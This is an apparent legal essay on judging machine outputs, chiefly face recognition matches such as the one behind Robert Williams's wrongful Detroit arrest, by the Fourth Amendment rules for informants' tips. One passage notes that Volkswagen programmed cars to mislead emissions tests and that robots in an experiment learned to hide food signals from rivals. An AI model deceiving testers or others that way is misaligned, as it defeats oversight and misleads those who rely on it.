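# Treating Machine Learning Outputs as Informants When Courts Judge Probable Cause

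## Probable cause, and how a face search enters a case

Probable cause is the amount of evidence the United States Constitution requires before police may arrest someone or a judge may issue a warrant. That evidence has traditionally come from people, such as a victim, a passer-by or a paid informant. Some investigations now start from a machine output, which is a match, alert, score or prediction that software produces and police use as a lead. Face recognition is the easiest kind to follow from beginning to end because one case is well documented. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on a wrong match. He sued the city, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, published much of the file. According to the ACLU's case page, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face match.

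### The standard and the warrant

The phrase "probable cause" comes from the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures and provides that "no Warrants shall issue, but upon probable cause ..." (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). The amendment does not specify how much evidence probable cause requires. The Supreme Court has described the standard as a fair probability, which is less than proof, and has refused to attach a percentage to it. An arrest is a seizure, so police need probable cause to make one, even in the many situations where they don't need a warrant.

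Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard than probable cause. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer who can point to specific facts suggesting a crime may stop someone briefly and ask questions, but may not take that person to jail on those facts alone. A conviction at trial requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which is far more than either. Because probable cause falls short of proof, an arrest can be lawful even if the person turns out to be innocent. Whether a warrant was defective depends on what the police knew when they asked for it and what they told the judge, so a wrong face match does not by itself show a defect.

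To get a warrant, an officer writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts supporting the request. A judge called a magistrate reads it and decides whether to issue the warrant. The suspect is not present and usually does not know about the request, since a warning would give a guilty person time to run or destroy evidence. Defence lawyers normally see the affidavit only after the arrest or search, when they can challenge it in court. Until then, the magistrate depends on the officer for all the facts, including any that weaken the officer's case.

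Whether police conduct a "search" under the Fourth Amendment when they run a face through a database is a privacy question, separate from whether the result is reliable enough to justify an arrest. The U.S. Supreme Court most recently addressed the privacy question in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which held in June that police conducted a search when they acquired a robbery suspect's phone location data from Google. The Court left it to lower courts to decide whether the warrant rested on probable cause, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

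### From a video frame to a candidate list

On October 2, 2018, a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Hour Detroit's *A Local Case Amplifies Opposition To Facial Recognition Technology* puts their value at $3,800. The store's cameras recorded him, and its security contractor gave the police video and three still frames. On March 8, 2019, a Detroit police analyst forwarded the stills to the Michigan State Police and asked for a face search.

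King (2023) gives the fullest technical account of that search in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*. King, a biometrics researcher at the Florida Institute of Technology, worked for Williams's lawyers at $255 an hour, so his opinions about who should have known better deserve some caution. His description of how face recognition systems work is less contentious. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) describe the same steps in *Peepers & Pixels*, though King is a co-author and they warn that practice varies between police agencies. The examiner who ran the Michigan search also testified under oath about what happened, in *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2023).

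A search starts with a probe image, the picture of the unknown suspect. Coulson picked one of the three stills and cropped other people out of it. The original frame measured 1920 by 1080 pixels, but King estimated that the thief's face measured only about 43 by 44, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told King that some of their products could work with about 35 pixels between the eyes if the light and the pose were good. Here the light was poor, the man's head was at an angle, and the cap hid his forehead and hairline.

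Next the software locates the face, resizes it and converts it into a template, a mathematical description of its features. King estimates that commercial programs use a face of roughly 70 to 90 pixels on each side. If so, the enlarged face in this case had at least two and a half times as many pixels as the camera had recorded. Software creates the extra pixels by interpolation, estimating each one from its neighbours. The exact figures are trade secrets, and King could not inspect the program as it stood in 2019.

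The program then compares the template with those in a gallery, a set of pictures of known people. Michigan's gallery held about 49 million images, including current and expired driving licences, state identity cards and arrest photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which is higher when the program measures a closer resemblance. Every vendor has its own scale, so no single number counts as a match across products. The score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. A larger gallery contains more lookalikes, so it produces more high scores for the wrong people.

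An agency can set a threshold, a minimum similarity score below which the system shows no faces; King gives 0.980 as an example. A search with a strict threshold may return nothing, which is useful to know. The agency can instead have the system return a fixed number of faces, however low their scores. Michigan's system appears to have worked this way, because each of its two programs always returned either 243 candidates or none. The returned faces, ranked by similarity, make up the candidate list.

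On a list without a threshold, a candidate's rank shows only how he compares with the rest of the gallery. If the thief had never held a Michigan licence or been arrested there, the system would still have produced 243 names, all of them wrong. Even if the thief's picture was on the list, as many as 242 of the 243 entries would show somebody else. No one in Detroit or at the state police could know beforehand which was the case.

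The search produced these results:

| System | Age of the program | Candidates returned | Where Williams appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank One | about 2018 | 243 | Ninth, on an expired licence photo |
| NEC | about 2011 | 243 | Nowhere |
| FBI | unknown | None | Nowhere |

Some of these absences count for more than others. King doubts that the old NEC program could have handled such a poor image, so its failure to return Williams is only weak evidence in Williams's favour. Nobody established why the FBI's system returned nothing, though King thinks image quality was the likely reason. Rank One's omission counts for more. The gallery also held Williams's current licence photo, taken closer to the date of the theft, but Rank One left it off the list while ranking his old picture ninth. King would have expected both to appear if the match were sound. He never saw the scores, so he could not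 say how far apart the two pictures' scores were.

### From the candidate list to an arrest

Software ranks the candidates, but a person decides whether any of them becomes a lead. Clare Garvie, a researcher who advises defence lawyers, stressed in an affidavit available from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2019) that a face search involves several human decisions, and that a different choice at any of them can change the result.

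Coulson compared the pictures by eye, looking at features such as the nostrils, the lips and the creases around the eyes. She usually examined about the first 25 candidates when the probe image was clear and up to 150 when it was poor, but she could not remember how many she had examined that day. The scores appeared directly below the photographs, but she testified that she did not look at them. She settled on Williams because of several resemblances ("I loved the tip of his nose"). She knew that he was missing from the NEC list but did not act on this, and no protocol required her to. She also did not check whether the licence was current.

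She also filled in a form covering 13 features of the head and face. By King's reading, eight were hidden or partly hidden, leaving the eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair. She rated the probe image "poor". The state police kept this form. According to Coulson's deposition, they do not send it to the agency that asked for the search.

At noon on March 11 Coulson emailed her lead report for review to a senior manager, who approved it four minutes later. The manager received the probe image and the old licence photo, but not the candidate list or the form. She could judge whether the two faces looked alike, but she could not see that eight other people had ranked above Williams or how little of the face Coulson had been able to compare.

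The report the Detroit police received carried a warning in capitals: "IT IS AN INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY AND IS NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO ARREST". According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the report omitted the similarity score and the other candidates, and the police did not ask for them. The department's crime intelligence unit passed the report to the detectives without making its own comparison.

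The complaint is the most detailed source for what the detectives did next, but it is one side's account. King's summary of the police records and depositions supports it on the main points of the lineup. The city settled in 2024 without admitting liability, under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024).

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. A salesperson had talked with the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, in good light, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court, and Bussa's attempts to show them photographs failed. He turned to Katherine Johnston, who worked for a firm that Shinola had hired to prevent theft. Johnston had not been in the store that day and had never seen the thief or Williams in person. She knew the thief's appearance only from the surveillance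 video, which the police already had.

On July 30 she looked at six photographs, one of them Williams's current licence picture. The complaint alleges that another detective had already told her about the face recognition match, that she held a still from the video as she compared the faces, and that Bussa, who knew which man was the suspect, stood a few feet away. She picked Williams. She had compared a photograph with a video frame, much as Coulson had in March, but no one has mentioned her having any training in the task.

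The same day, Bussa wrote his warrant request, which in Detroit served as the officer's affidavit. He wrote that "Facial recognition came back with a hit" for Williams and that Johnston had identified him from the photographs. According to the complaint, he did not mention that Johnston was not an eyewitness, that the probe image was dark and blurred, or that the matching picture came from an expired licence. The supervisor who signed the request worked in the department's timekeeping office and had no investigative experience. The county prosecutor authorised it on August 24, and it went before a magistrate the next day. Neither the prosecutor nor the magistrate received the video.

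The magistrate had two pieces of evidence, a face search hit and a lineup pick, and both came from the same few seconds of bad footage. Nothing else in the request, such as a fingerprint, a car or a phone record, connected Williams to the store. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft.

Police arrested Williams in his driveway on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When officers showed him the still, he held it beside his face and asked whether they couldn't tell it was someone else. Within days the detective on the case concluded that Williams was not the man in the video, and prosecutors dropped the charge on January 23.

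None of the agencies involved claims that a face match is enough for an arrest, and the state police printed on the lead report that it is not. A Detroit police sergeant, quoted in KUOW's *The Computer Got It Wrong*, said that officers also need corroborating evidence and probable cause. That leaves open how much a match should add to the other evidence, and what a magistrate should learn about it before deciding. *Facial Recognition Technology and Law Enforcement* (Santamaria, 2020), a survey of the law for Congress's research service, found that few courts seemed to have considered the point and that the nearest comparisons were informants and police dogs. Courts already ask whether there is reason to believe an informant, how the informant knows what they report, and what the police have confirmed for themselves. The question is whether a magistrate can apply the same tests to a machine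 output, and whether those tests would catch a lead as weak as the one against Williams.

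## How courts judge tips from informants

An informant is a person outside the police, named or anonymous, who reports a crime or a suspect. The report usually reaches the magistrate through an officer who can swear only that somebody made it. Courts allow an affidavit to rest on hearsay, which is one person's account of what another person said, and the source need not appear before the magistrate. Since the 1960s, the Supreme Court has worked out what else an officer must supply so that a magistrate can judge an absent source.

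### Veracity and basis of knowledge

The modern rules begin with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964). Two Houston officers wanted to search Aguilar's home for drugs. They swore that they had "received reliable information from a credible person" and believed that heroin was there, but offered no other facts. A justice of the peace issued the warrant, the police found heroin, and Aguilar received a 20-year sentence. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the officers had called their source credible without giving the judge any way to check.

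Justice Goldberg's majority opinion required an affidavit to contain some facts about the source's veracity and some about its basis of knowledge. Veracity is whether there is reason to believe the source, because of its honesty, record or accountability. Basis of knowledge is how the source came to know what it reports. Lawyers came to call this requirement the two-pronged test.

One prong guards against an honest informant who passes on gossip, and the other against an informant, such as a dealer's rival, who knows exactly what is in the flat and lies about it. Goldberg was also closing a loophole in the rule from *Nathanson v. United States* (1933) that an officer's sworn belief, without supporting facts, was not enough for a warrant. If an unexplained tip were enough, an officer with a hunch could mention it to a colleague, who could then swear to having heard it from a credible person.

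Five years later, in *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court applied the test to a much more detailed affidavit. FBI agents had watched William Spinelli on five days in August 1965. They saw him drive into St. Louis and park near an apartment building, and once saw him enter a particular apartment. The apartment had two telephones, listed under someone else's name. An informant whom the FBI called reliable had reported that Spinelli was taking bets on those numbers.

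The tip failed on veracity because the agent gave no reason for calling the informant reliable. It also failed on basis of knowledge, because nothing showed that the informant had placed a bet with Spinelli or seen him at work. Justice Harlan wrote that a report with so little detail could have come from "an offhand remark heard at a neighborhood bar". The surveillance added little, because crossing a bridge and visiting an apartment with two telephones is ordinary behavior. The Court gave no weight to the agent's sworn statement that the police knew Spinelli as a gambler.

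Harlan allowed two ways to make up for a weak tip. If an informant did not explain how he knew something, a very detailed account might show that he was relying on more than rumour. The police could also corroborate the tip by independently establishing facts that supported it. Under *Spinelli*, a corroborated tip had to be as trustworthy as one that would have passed both prongs on its own.

### The letter about the Gateses

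On May 3, 1978, the police in Bloomingdale, a suburb of Chicago, received an anonymous handwritten letter. The writer accused a married couple, Lance and Sue Gates, of living entirely off drug sales and described how they fetched their supplies from Florida. A detective named Mader looked into it, with help from federal drug agents, and asked for a warrant to search the couple's home and car. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) reproduces the letter and recounts the police work, so it is possible to compare the two:

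| The writer's claim | What the police knew when they applied |
|---|---|
| The couple live in a condominium on Greenway | Records gave an address there |
| Sue will drive to Florida on May 3 | A motel room in West Palm Beach was in her name; nobody had seen her travel |
| Lance will fly down a few days later | He flew there on May 5 and went to that room |
| Lance will drive the car back | At 7 the next morning he headed north in a car with his licence plate |
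| Sue will fly home | A woman whom the agents did not identify left in the car with Lance |
| The car will carry over $100,000 in drugs, and as much again is in the basement | Nothing |

The judge issued the warrant. The couple reached home about 22 hours after leaving Florida, and the waiting officers found roughly 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk and more in the house. That discovery could not help justify the warrant, because the judge had not known of it when issuing it.

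Three levels of Illinois courts held that the police lacked probable cause. The state's highest court applied the two prongs separately. Nobody knew who had written the letter, so there was no reason to think the writer was honest, and the police had confirmed only innocent activity. The writer had not explained how he or she knew about the drugs, and the court found too little detail in the letter to infer a reliable source.

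The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the letter alone was not enough, but replaced the test. Justice Rehnquist, writing for five of the nine justices, adopted a "totality of the circumstances" test, under which strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another. Veracity and basis of knowledge still matter, but a tip no longer has to pass each separately. The magistrate asks whether everything in the affidavit, taken together, shows "a fair probability" that the police will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. A court that later reviews the warrant applies a more forgiving standard, asking only whether the magistrate had a "substantial basis" for thinking so.

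Rehnquist gave examples of how the factors can offset each other. An informant whose predictions about local crime are unusually reliable may be believable even if he once fails to explain how he knows. A plainly honest citizen who would face prosecution for a false report needs little questioning about how he knows. A tip from an informant with suspect motives deserves more weight if he describes in detail something he saw himself.

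Rehnquist's reasons for the change were mostly practical. Police officers without legal training write affidavits in a hurry, and some of the magistrates who read them are not lawyers either. Lower courts had also applied the prongs in ways that are hard to defend. In one Texas case, a robber confessed, handed over $800 of the stolen cash and told police that the gun was in his accomplice's apartment. A court threw out the warrant because the affidavit did not adequately explain how the robber knew where the gun was. Rehnquist added that anonymous tips sometimes help police solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved, but would seldom pass either prong if courts applied the test strictly.

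The letter passed the new test. Rehnquist thought that flying to a known source of drugs, staying one night in a motel and immediately driving north suggested a drug run as much as a holiday. The writer had also predicted travel plans that few outsiders would know, and someone with that much access to the couple could well know about the drugs too. He conceded that a talkative neighbour or a travel agent might have known the plans, but held that probable cause does not require police to rule that out.

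He kept a minimum requirement that a magistrate may not issue a warrant on somebody's bare conclusion, so the affidavits in *Nathanson* and *Aguilar* would still fail.

Justice White voted to uphold the warrant but would have kept the two prongs, both of which he believed the corroborated letter satisfied. The U.S. Supreme Court had never let an honest, experienced officer obtain a warrant by swearing to an unexplained belief, and White argued that it would be odd for an honest informant's unexplained belief to count for more. He worried that the majority's decision "may foretell an evisceration of the probable-cause standard".

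In dissent, Justice Brennan shared that worry. He defended the old test because it showed officers what to include in an affidavit and magistrates what to ask for. He thought this guidance would help a magistrate without legal training more than an appeal to common sense. Without it, he feared, the police or their informants would in effect decide what amounted to probable cause. Rayner (1983), in *Illinois v Gates*, likewise argued that courts would now find probable cause on evidence they had previously considered inadequate.

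Justice Stevens disputed the facts. If Sue had flown home as the letter predicted, one spouse would always have been in Bloomingdale, as if guarding something. In fact both were in Florida, and the house stood empty. A husband who joins his wife in Florida and drives home with her is also much less unusual than a couple who take turns with the car. Stevens's objection is strongest for the search of the house. The trip had some bearing on what might be in the car, but the police had seen nothing that bore on what might be in the basement. For the basement, they relied entirely on the inference that a writer who was mostly right about travel was also right about drugs.

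### What innocent details can prove

Police can seldom confirm the crime itself before they ask for a warrant, so they usually confirm the lawful details in an informant's tip. The standard example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Draper v. United States* (1959). An informant named Hereford, whose information a federal narcotics agent had always found accurate, reported that Draper would return to Denver by train from Chicago on one of two mornings, carrying heroin. He described Draper's build, clothes, bag and fast walk. On the second morning the agent saw a man who fitted the description, arrested him without a warrant and found heroin. The Court upheld the arrest, although the agent had confirmed only innocent details beforehand, since Hereford had been right on every point that could be checked.

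Justice White examined this reasoning in a separate opinion in *Spinelli*. He pointed out that confirming nine facts does not prove a tenth, since nobody would arrest a person merely for getting off that train with a zipper bag and walking briskly. The nine facts help only as evidence of the informant's reliability. White imagined an informant who reports gambling equipment in Apartment 607 and then describes Apartment 201 perfectly. His accuracy about 201 is no reason to believe him about 607. In White's harder example, the informant reports drugs in a locked safe in Apartment 300, and the building manager confirms everything except the safe's contents. White doubted that this made the drugs much more likely, because the informant could have heard about the safe from somebody else.

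The value of a confirmed detail therefore depends on who could have known it. Neighbours know what car a woman drives and when she leaves for work. Anyone with a grudge can add true facts like these to a false accusation, and the police will confirm them. A confirmed detail makes the accusation more likely to be true only if people who know of the crime get that detail right more often than gossips and liars do. Unlike Draper's height, his outfit on a particular morning meets that condition fairly well, because he may have chosen it so that an accomplice could recognise him.

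The Court has sometimes accepted an informant's knowledge of a person's habits as a substitute for knowledge of a crime, though the two are different. *Alabama v. White* (1990) stretches this inference furthest, although it concerned a roadside stop and so required only reasonable suspicion. An anonymous caller told police in Montgomery that Vanessa White would leave a certain apartment at a certain time in a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken taillight. The caller said she would drive to Dobey's Motel with about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case.

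Officers watched a woman leave the building empty-handed, get into the car and take the most direct route towards the motel, about four miles with several turns. They stopped her just before she got there. She agreed to a search, and they found marijuana in an attaché case in the car and, later, three milligrams of cocaine in her purse. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the stop but called it "a close case". The majority gave little weight to the parked car, which anyone could have seen. It gave more weight to the prediction of her journey, reasoning that few people know another person's itinerary and that those who do are likely to know about that person's illegal activities too.

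Stevens, dissenting again, thought the last step was unsound. For all the police knew, he argued, White worked the evening shift at the motel, so her neighbours and colleagues could have predicted the trip. He added that the caller might even have been another officer with a hunch. Stevens's objection is a good one, because the majority treated the caller's familiarity with White's movements as evidence of familiarity with the contents of her luggage. Smith and Jacobs (1996), in *Alabama v. White and Its Progeny*, also questioned the ruling.

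In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000) the Court refused to go further. An anonymous caller told Miami-Dade police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three Black males there, frisked the one in a plaid shirt, who was 15, and took a gun from his pocket. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that police may generally stop and frisk someone on a tip about a concealed gun once they have promptly confirmed the tip's innocent details. The ACLU warned that relying on such tips would invite officers to invent them and leave judges with little to review.

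The justices unanimously held the frisk unlawful. Justice Ginsburg explained that an accurate description helps police find the person the caller means, but does not show that the caller knows about any hidden crime. To justify a stop, a tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality". The caller had predicted nothing and had not explained how he or she knew about the gun. Finding the gun did not make the frisk lawful. The Court also rejected a special exception for firearms, though it left open whether a report of a bomb might need less support.

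*Navarette v. California* (2014) shows how a first-hand account can strengthen a tip. A 911 caller reported that a silver Ford pickup had just run the caller off a California highway, and gave its licence plate number. About 18 minutes later, an officer spotted the truck about 19 miles away. He followed it for about five minutes and saw nothing wrong with the driving, but he stopped it, and the police found 30 pounds of marijuana. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the officer had reasonable suspicion of drunk driving.

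The police had confirmed little more than in *J.L.*, only that a vehicle matching the description was roughly where it should have been. Justice Thomas instead found the tip reliable because the caller claimed direct knowledge of being run off the road and reported it promptly, which left little time to invent a story. The 911 system can also record and trace callers, which makes lying riskier. Justice Scalia replied in dissent that any passing motorist could have described the truck, and that several minutes of faultless driving should have made the officer doubt that its driver was drunk. His second point applies beyond traffic stops. In any investigation, officers who look for confirmation and find the opposite ought to trust the tip less.

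### Which sources courts trust, and why

Courts do not start from the same position with every source. In the Alameda County District Attorney's *Probable Cause*, a guide to California law, prosecutors set out who receives a presumption of reliability:

| Source | Starting position | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | Reliable | Speaks from personal knowledge |
| Named citizen | Reliable | Usually a victim or eyewitness whom police can hold to account |
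| Informant with a record | Reliable | Earlier tips proved accurate |
| 911 caller | No presumption, but some credit | Most callers know that police can trace them |
| Informant without a record | Unreliable | Tip has little value without corroboration |

Courts also presume that routine government and business records, such as driving licence files and telephone records, are reliable. Despite these presumptions, an affidavit that contains only a conclusion is not enough, since even a police officer must state the facts behind a belief. A judge who doubts an informant can sometimes hear from that person directly, under oath and in private.

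A paid or otherwise self-interested informant usually earns trust by having given accurate tips before. The Alameda County District Attorney tells officers to state how many accurate tips the informant has given and how the officers know they were accurate. Calling the informant "reliable" achieves nothing, because the judge decides that. There is no minimum number of accurate tips. California courts have accepted one, and a federal appeals court held that six good drug tips in three months outweighed doubts about an informant's motives and past.

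These counts of successes are not success rates, since an officer can truthfully report six accurate tips from someone who has given sixty. A California court has ruled that an informant does not automatically become unreliable when a search finds nothing, because dealers move or sell their stock. That reasoning is fair, but it means that accurate tips help an informant's record more than failed searches hurt it.

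Accountability matters because a person who can be punished for lying has a reason not to. Courts therefore trust a named citizen more than an anonymous caller, and Justice Thomas emphasized call tracing in *Navarette* for the same reason. Accountability does not prevent honest mistakes, however, and it has no obvious meaning for software. Courts also consider motive. A witness who wants a reward, a shorter sentence or revenge loses the presumption of reliability that a citizen receives. Officers must tell the court if they have reason to distrust a tip, such as knowing that the informant and the suspect are enemies.

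Courts also give weight to a statement against the speaker's own interest, reasoning that people rarely admit to crimes they didn't commit. The informant must have known that the statement might reach the police, and the statement must not shift most of the blame onto the suspect. A buyer who admits a purchase in order to name the seller may be shifting blame in this way.

First-hand detail supports both an informant's veracity and basis of knowledge, but only if outsiders could not easily have obtained it. The Alameda prosecutors warn that confirming a suspect's name, address, appearance or car is usually not enough. They add that two untested informants can support each other if each obtained the information independently. If one heard it from the other, or both heard it from the same person, their agreement adds almost nothing.

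### Courts that kept the two prongs

*Gates* interprets the federal Constitution, which sets a minimum, and state courts may hold that their own constitutions require more. Illinois adopted the *Gates* test as its own in 1984, but the highest courts of Washington, Massachusetts, Alaska, New York and New Mexico kept the two-prong test during the 1980s. Relying on state law, Vermont's supreme court also declined to follow *Gates* in *State v. Chaplin* (2012).

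Massachusetts reached that position after a dispute with the U.S. Supreme Court. Its highest court had struck down a warrant to search a motor home for stolen goods, and in 1984 the Supreme Court reversed that decision under *Gates*. When the case returned, in *Commonwealth v. Upton* (1985), the state court relied on the Massachusetts constitution and threw out the warrant again. It called the federal test "unacceptably shapeless and permissive" and expected the two prongs to encourage more careful police work. The New York court gave similar reasons in *People v. Griminger* (1988), where it favored predictable, precise rules and did not think the looser test protected people's rights well enough.

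These states still allow corroboration to make up for a tip's failure on one prong, so many cases would come out the same way under either test. The tests differ when an informant has an excellent record but does not explain how he knows what he reports. Under *Gates*, the record may make up for the missing explanation. In a two-prong state, the police must find something that fills that particular gap. Washington's court added in *State v. Jackson* (1984) that confirming innocuous details, common knowledge or easily predicted events should not be enough.

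Some state courts that kept the stricter rule later dropped it. Connecticut's supreme court kept the two-prong test in 1985 but abandoned it in 1991, and Tennessee's supreme court adopted *Gates* in 2017 after almost three decades under the older test.

Canadian courts follow Justice Bertha Wilson's opinion in *R. v. Debot* (1989) and ask whether the information was compelling, whether the source was credible, and whether the police corroborated the tip before they searched. Whether a tip is compelling depends on much the same things as basis of knowledge, including how detailed the tip is and whether it rests on more than rumour. As under *Gates*, strength on one question can make up for weakness on another. But Wilson added that police may need to confirm more when they cannot assess the source's credibility, or when the tip has so few details that an innocent person might fit it by coincidence.

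## Whether a machine output is like an informant

Police already use machine outputs much as they use tips, as a reason to look more closely at somebody. The argument that a magistrate should judge them like tips has four premises:

1. A machine output is a report from a source other than the officer who swears the affidavit.
2. A magistrate needs grounds for believing such a source before relying on it.
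3. Those grounds are veracity, basis of knowledge and corroboration.
4. The police can establish a counterpart to each of these for software.

If all four hold, a magistrate can judge a machine output by the rules for informants.

The need for grounds follows from *Aguilar*. An officer who swears that "a reliable program" picked out the suspect gives the magistrate no more to check than the Houston officers did in that case. Courts presume that some sources, such as named citizens and routine business records, are reliable, so anyone who wants to skip this step for software has to argue that it deserves the same presumption. Veracity, basis of knowledge and corroboration would be the wrong tests if software could fail in ways that none of them covers. Finding a counterpart to each is the hardest step, because it depends on what the police can find out. Somebody must have measured the program's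 errors on pictures like the probe image, somebody must be able to explain what the output rests on, and the other evidence must be independent of the output. Whether these conditions are met may vary from one product to the next.

### Who makes the report

The idea that a machine can be a source in its own right comes largely from *Machine Testimony* (2017), by the law professor Andrea Roth. She begins with the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom officers arrested near the Mexican border in 2003 and charged with illegally re-entering the United States. He said he had been on the Mexican side, but an officer had entered her GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labelled marker north of the border. A federal appeals court accepted that the marker would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had put it there by hand, but treated it as physical evidence because a machine had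 placed it. Yet a jury cannot judge the marker by looking at it, as it can a bloodstained knife. It has to decide whether to believe the source, which for Roth puts the machine's credibility at issue.

Some courts and litigants have argued that the real source is whoever wrote or ran the program. Roth rejects this because a programmer has not witnessed the events the program reports. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court reasoned that the technicians who ran a blood sample through a machine could not themselves have confirmed or denied that the sample contained drugs, and could only refer to the printed data. The designers of programs that learn from examples often cannot predict the results. Roth also considers it irrelevant whether machines think. The law tests a source's credibility to reach accurate decisions, and that reason applies to any source that can be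 wrong.

Some machines only relay a person's words, as when a computer delivers an email. A licence plate reader relays people's reports of thefts when it finds a plate number on a list of them, but its software must first read the plate, and may misread it.

A face search also mixes software and people. In Robert Williams's case, the program ranked him ninth, and Jennifer Coulson, the state police examiner, chose him over everyone else on the list. Roth uses the term "distributed cognition" for results that people and technology produce together. The lead therefore came from a source other than Detective Bussa, but that source was a program and an examiner together. Bussa reported only a "hit", which left out Coulson's part in choosing Williams.

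Roth writes about trials, where the defence can at least question the people who operated the machine. Her concern is more pressing when an officer applies for a warrant, because the defence cannot question them at that stage.

### Misleading without lying

Two of the usual reasons for doubting or trusting a person, grudges and fear of prosecution for a false report, do not apply to a program. Roth describes several ways a program's output can still lead people to a false conclusion.

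A designer may program a machine to give false outputs, as Volkswagen engineers did with diesel cars that reported misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. Deception can also emerge without anyone planning it. In a 2009 experiment, robots competing for food came to suppress signals that would have led other robots to the food.

An output can be accurate but unclear. Roth imagines an eyewitness who tells police he is "damn sure" and means about 80 per cent, while the jury takes him to mean 99. A thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct correctly measures the air from the duct, but anyone who takes the reading for the temperature of the room will be wrong. Bussa's word "hit" was similarly unclear. A magistrate could have taken it to mean a near-certain identification, when it referred to an examiner's choice from a list with no threshold.

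A machine's analysis may be faulty. A breath-testing machine has to distinguish alcohol from acetone, which can look similar to an infrared sensor. Experts who reviewed the source code of one such device, the Alcotest 7110, found it generally reliable but with enough shortcomings that New Jersey's highest court ordered changes. A coding mistake in DNA software altered the statistics in several Queensland cases, generally by no more than a factor of ten. Glitches in Apple's Find My iPhone have sent people looking for stolen phones to the wrong places. Programs that learn from examples can also pick up a false pattern. Roth imagines one trained on 300 street encounters that treats three handshakes in a row as a sign of drug dealing.

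The rules for informants can cover these failures, but veracity has to mean something different for a program. A person's veracity includes honesty as well as accuracy, but a program cannot choose to lie, so its veracity means its accuracy and the honesty of the people who built and ran it. Basis of knowledge needs less adjustment, since a program working from a blurred frame is much like a witness who had a poor view.

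A face recognition program is in one respect in a worse position than a witness who was at the scene, because it compares pictures, and all its information about the thief comes from footage the police already have. Katherine Johnston, the lineup witness who had seen only the video, had the same limitation. Gunshot sensors are closer to witnesses, since their microphones pick up the sound itself.

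Machine outputs also differ from informants' tips in scale. An informant may give the police a few dozen tips, and his mistakes are limited to those. One version of a program can produce thousands of leads for many departments. A flaw in it will recur wherever the conditions are similar, and can affect every department that uses the program until somebody finds it. Because flaws recur, testers can run the program on cases with known answers and measure how often it is wrong, which nobody can do with an informant. Running the same program again does not corroborate its output, just as an informant does not corroborate a story by repeating it.

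The company selling the software has motives, even though the software itself has none. Nutter (*Machine Learning Evidence*, 2019) gives the example of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples. Its creator had never revealed his complete method or faced cross-examination about it. Courts are wary of paid informants, and for the same reason a vendor's own accuracy figures deserve less weight than tests by someone with no financial interest in the software.

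### Dogs, instruments, eyewitnesses and profiles

The informant is not the only possible comparison. Others would require the police to show different things:

| Comparison | What the police would have to show | Outputs it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dog | Good results in controlled tests, and no sign that this alert was unsound | Alerts to something that a search can find |
| Measuring instrument | A sound method, recent calibration and correct operation | Breath tests and speed readings |
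| Eyewitness | A good view of the culprit and a fair identification procedure | An examiner's choice from a candidate list |
| Police profile | Facts about this person beyond a fit with the description | Crime forecasts and risk scores |

The law on drug dogs is the most developed. In 2006 Officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck in Florida for an expired licence plate. Wheetley's drug dog, Aldo, alerted at the driver's door. Wheetley found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he found 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again and Aldo alerted again, but the search turned up nothing of interest.

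Florida's supreme court ruled that the police had lacked probable cause. It wanted records showing how often Aldo had alerted in the field when no drugs were there, but Wheetley had recorded only the alerts that led to arrests. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Relying on *Gates*, Justice Kagan wrote that a fixed checklist was no more suitable for dogs than for human informants. She also considered field records a poor guide to a dog's reliability. If a dog misses drugs in a car, the officer usually never finds out. If it alerts to an empty car, it may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. But in a controlled test, the organisers know where the drugs are.

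Under *Harris*, a court may presume that a dog's alert supplies probable cause if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after controlled testing, or if the dog has recently completed a training programme that tested its skill. The defendant can challenge the testing or the particular alert, for instance by showing that the handler cued the dog or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. *Harris* is an example of how to extend the informant rules to a source that cannot lie.

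Kagan's presumption would be risky for face recognition because a match from a certified program could justify an arrest unless the defence undermined it, despite the warning printed on the Michigan lead report. A lingering smell can explain why a good dog alerts to an empty truck, but there is no comparable explanation when a program matches the wrong man. Certification on clear portraits would also be weak evidence that a program is accurate with an image as poor as the one from the Shinola store. The defence could argue that the poor image was an unfamiliar condition, but only at a hearing after the arrest. Kagan added that police want accurate dogs because false alerts waste time and create needless risks. Wrong face matches also waste police time, but most of the harm falls on the person arrested.

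*Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment*, a student note in the Harvard Law Review, uses the drug-sniffing dog as a model for algorithms that search government databases. It takes several conditions from Supreme Court cases, including that the dog have a low false-positive rate and recognise only illegal activity. The note is about privacy, but the second condition shows a weakness in the comparison. Unlike a drug dog, which detects the smell of contraband, a face search detects resemblance, which is not illegal.

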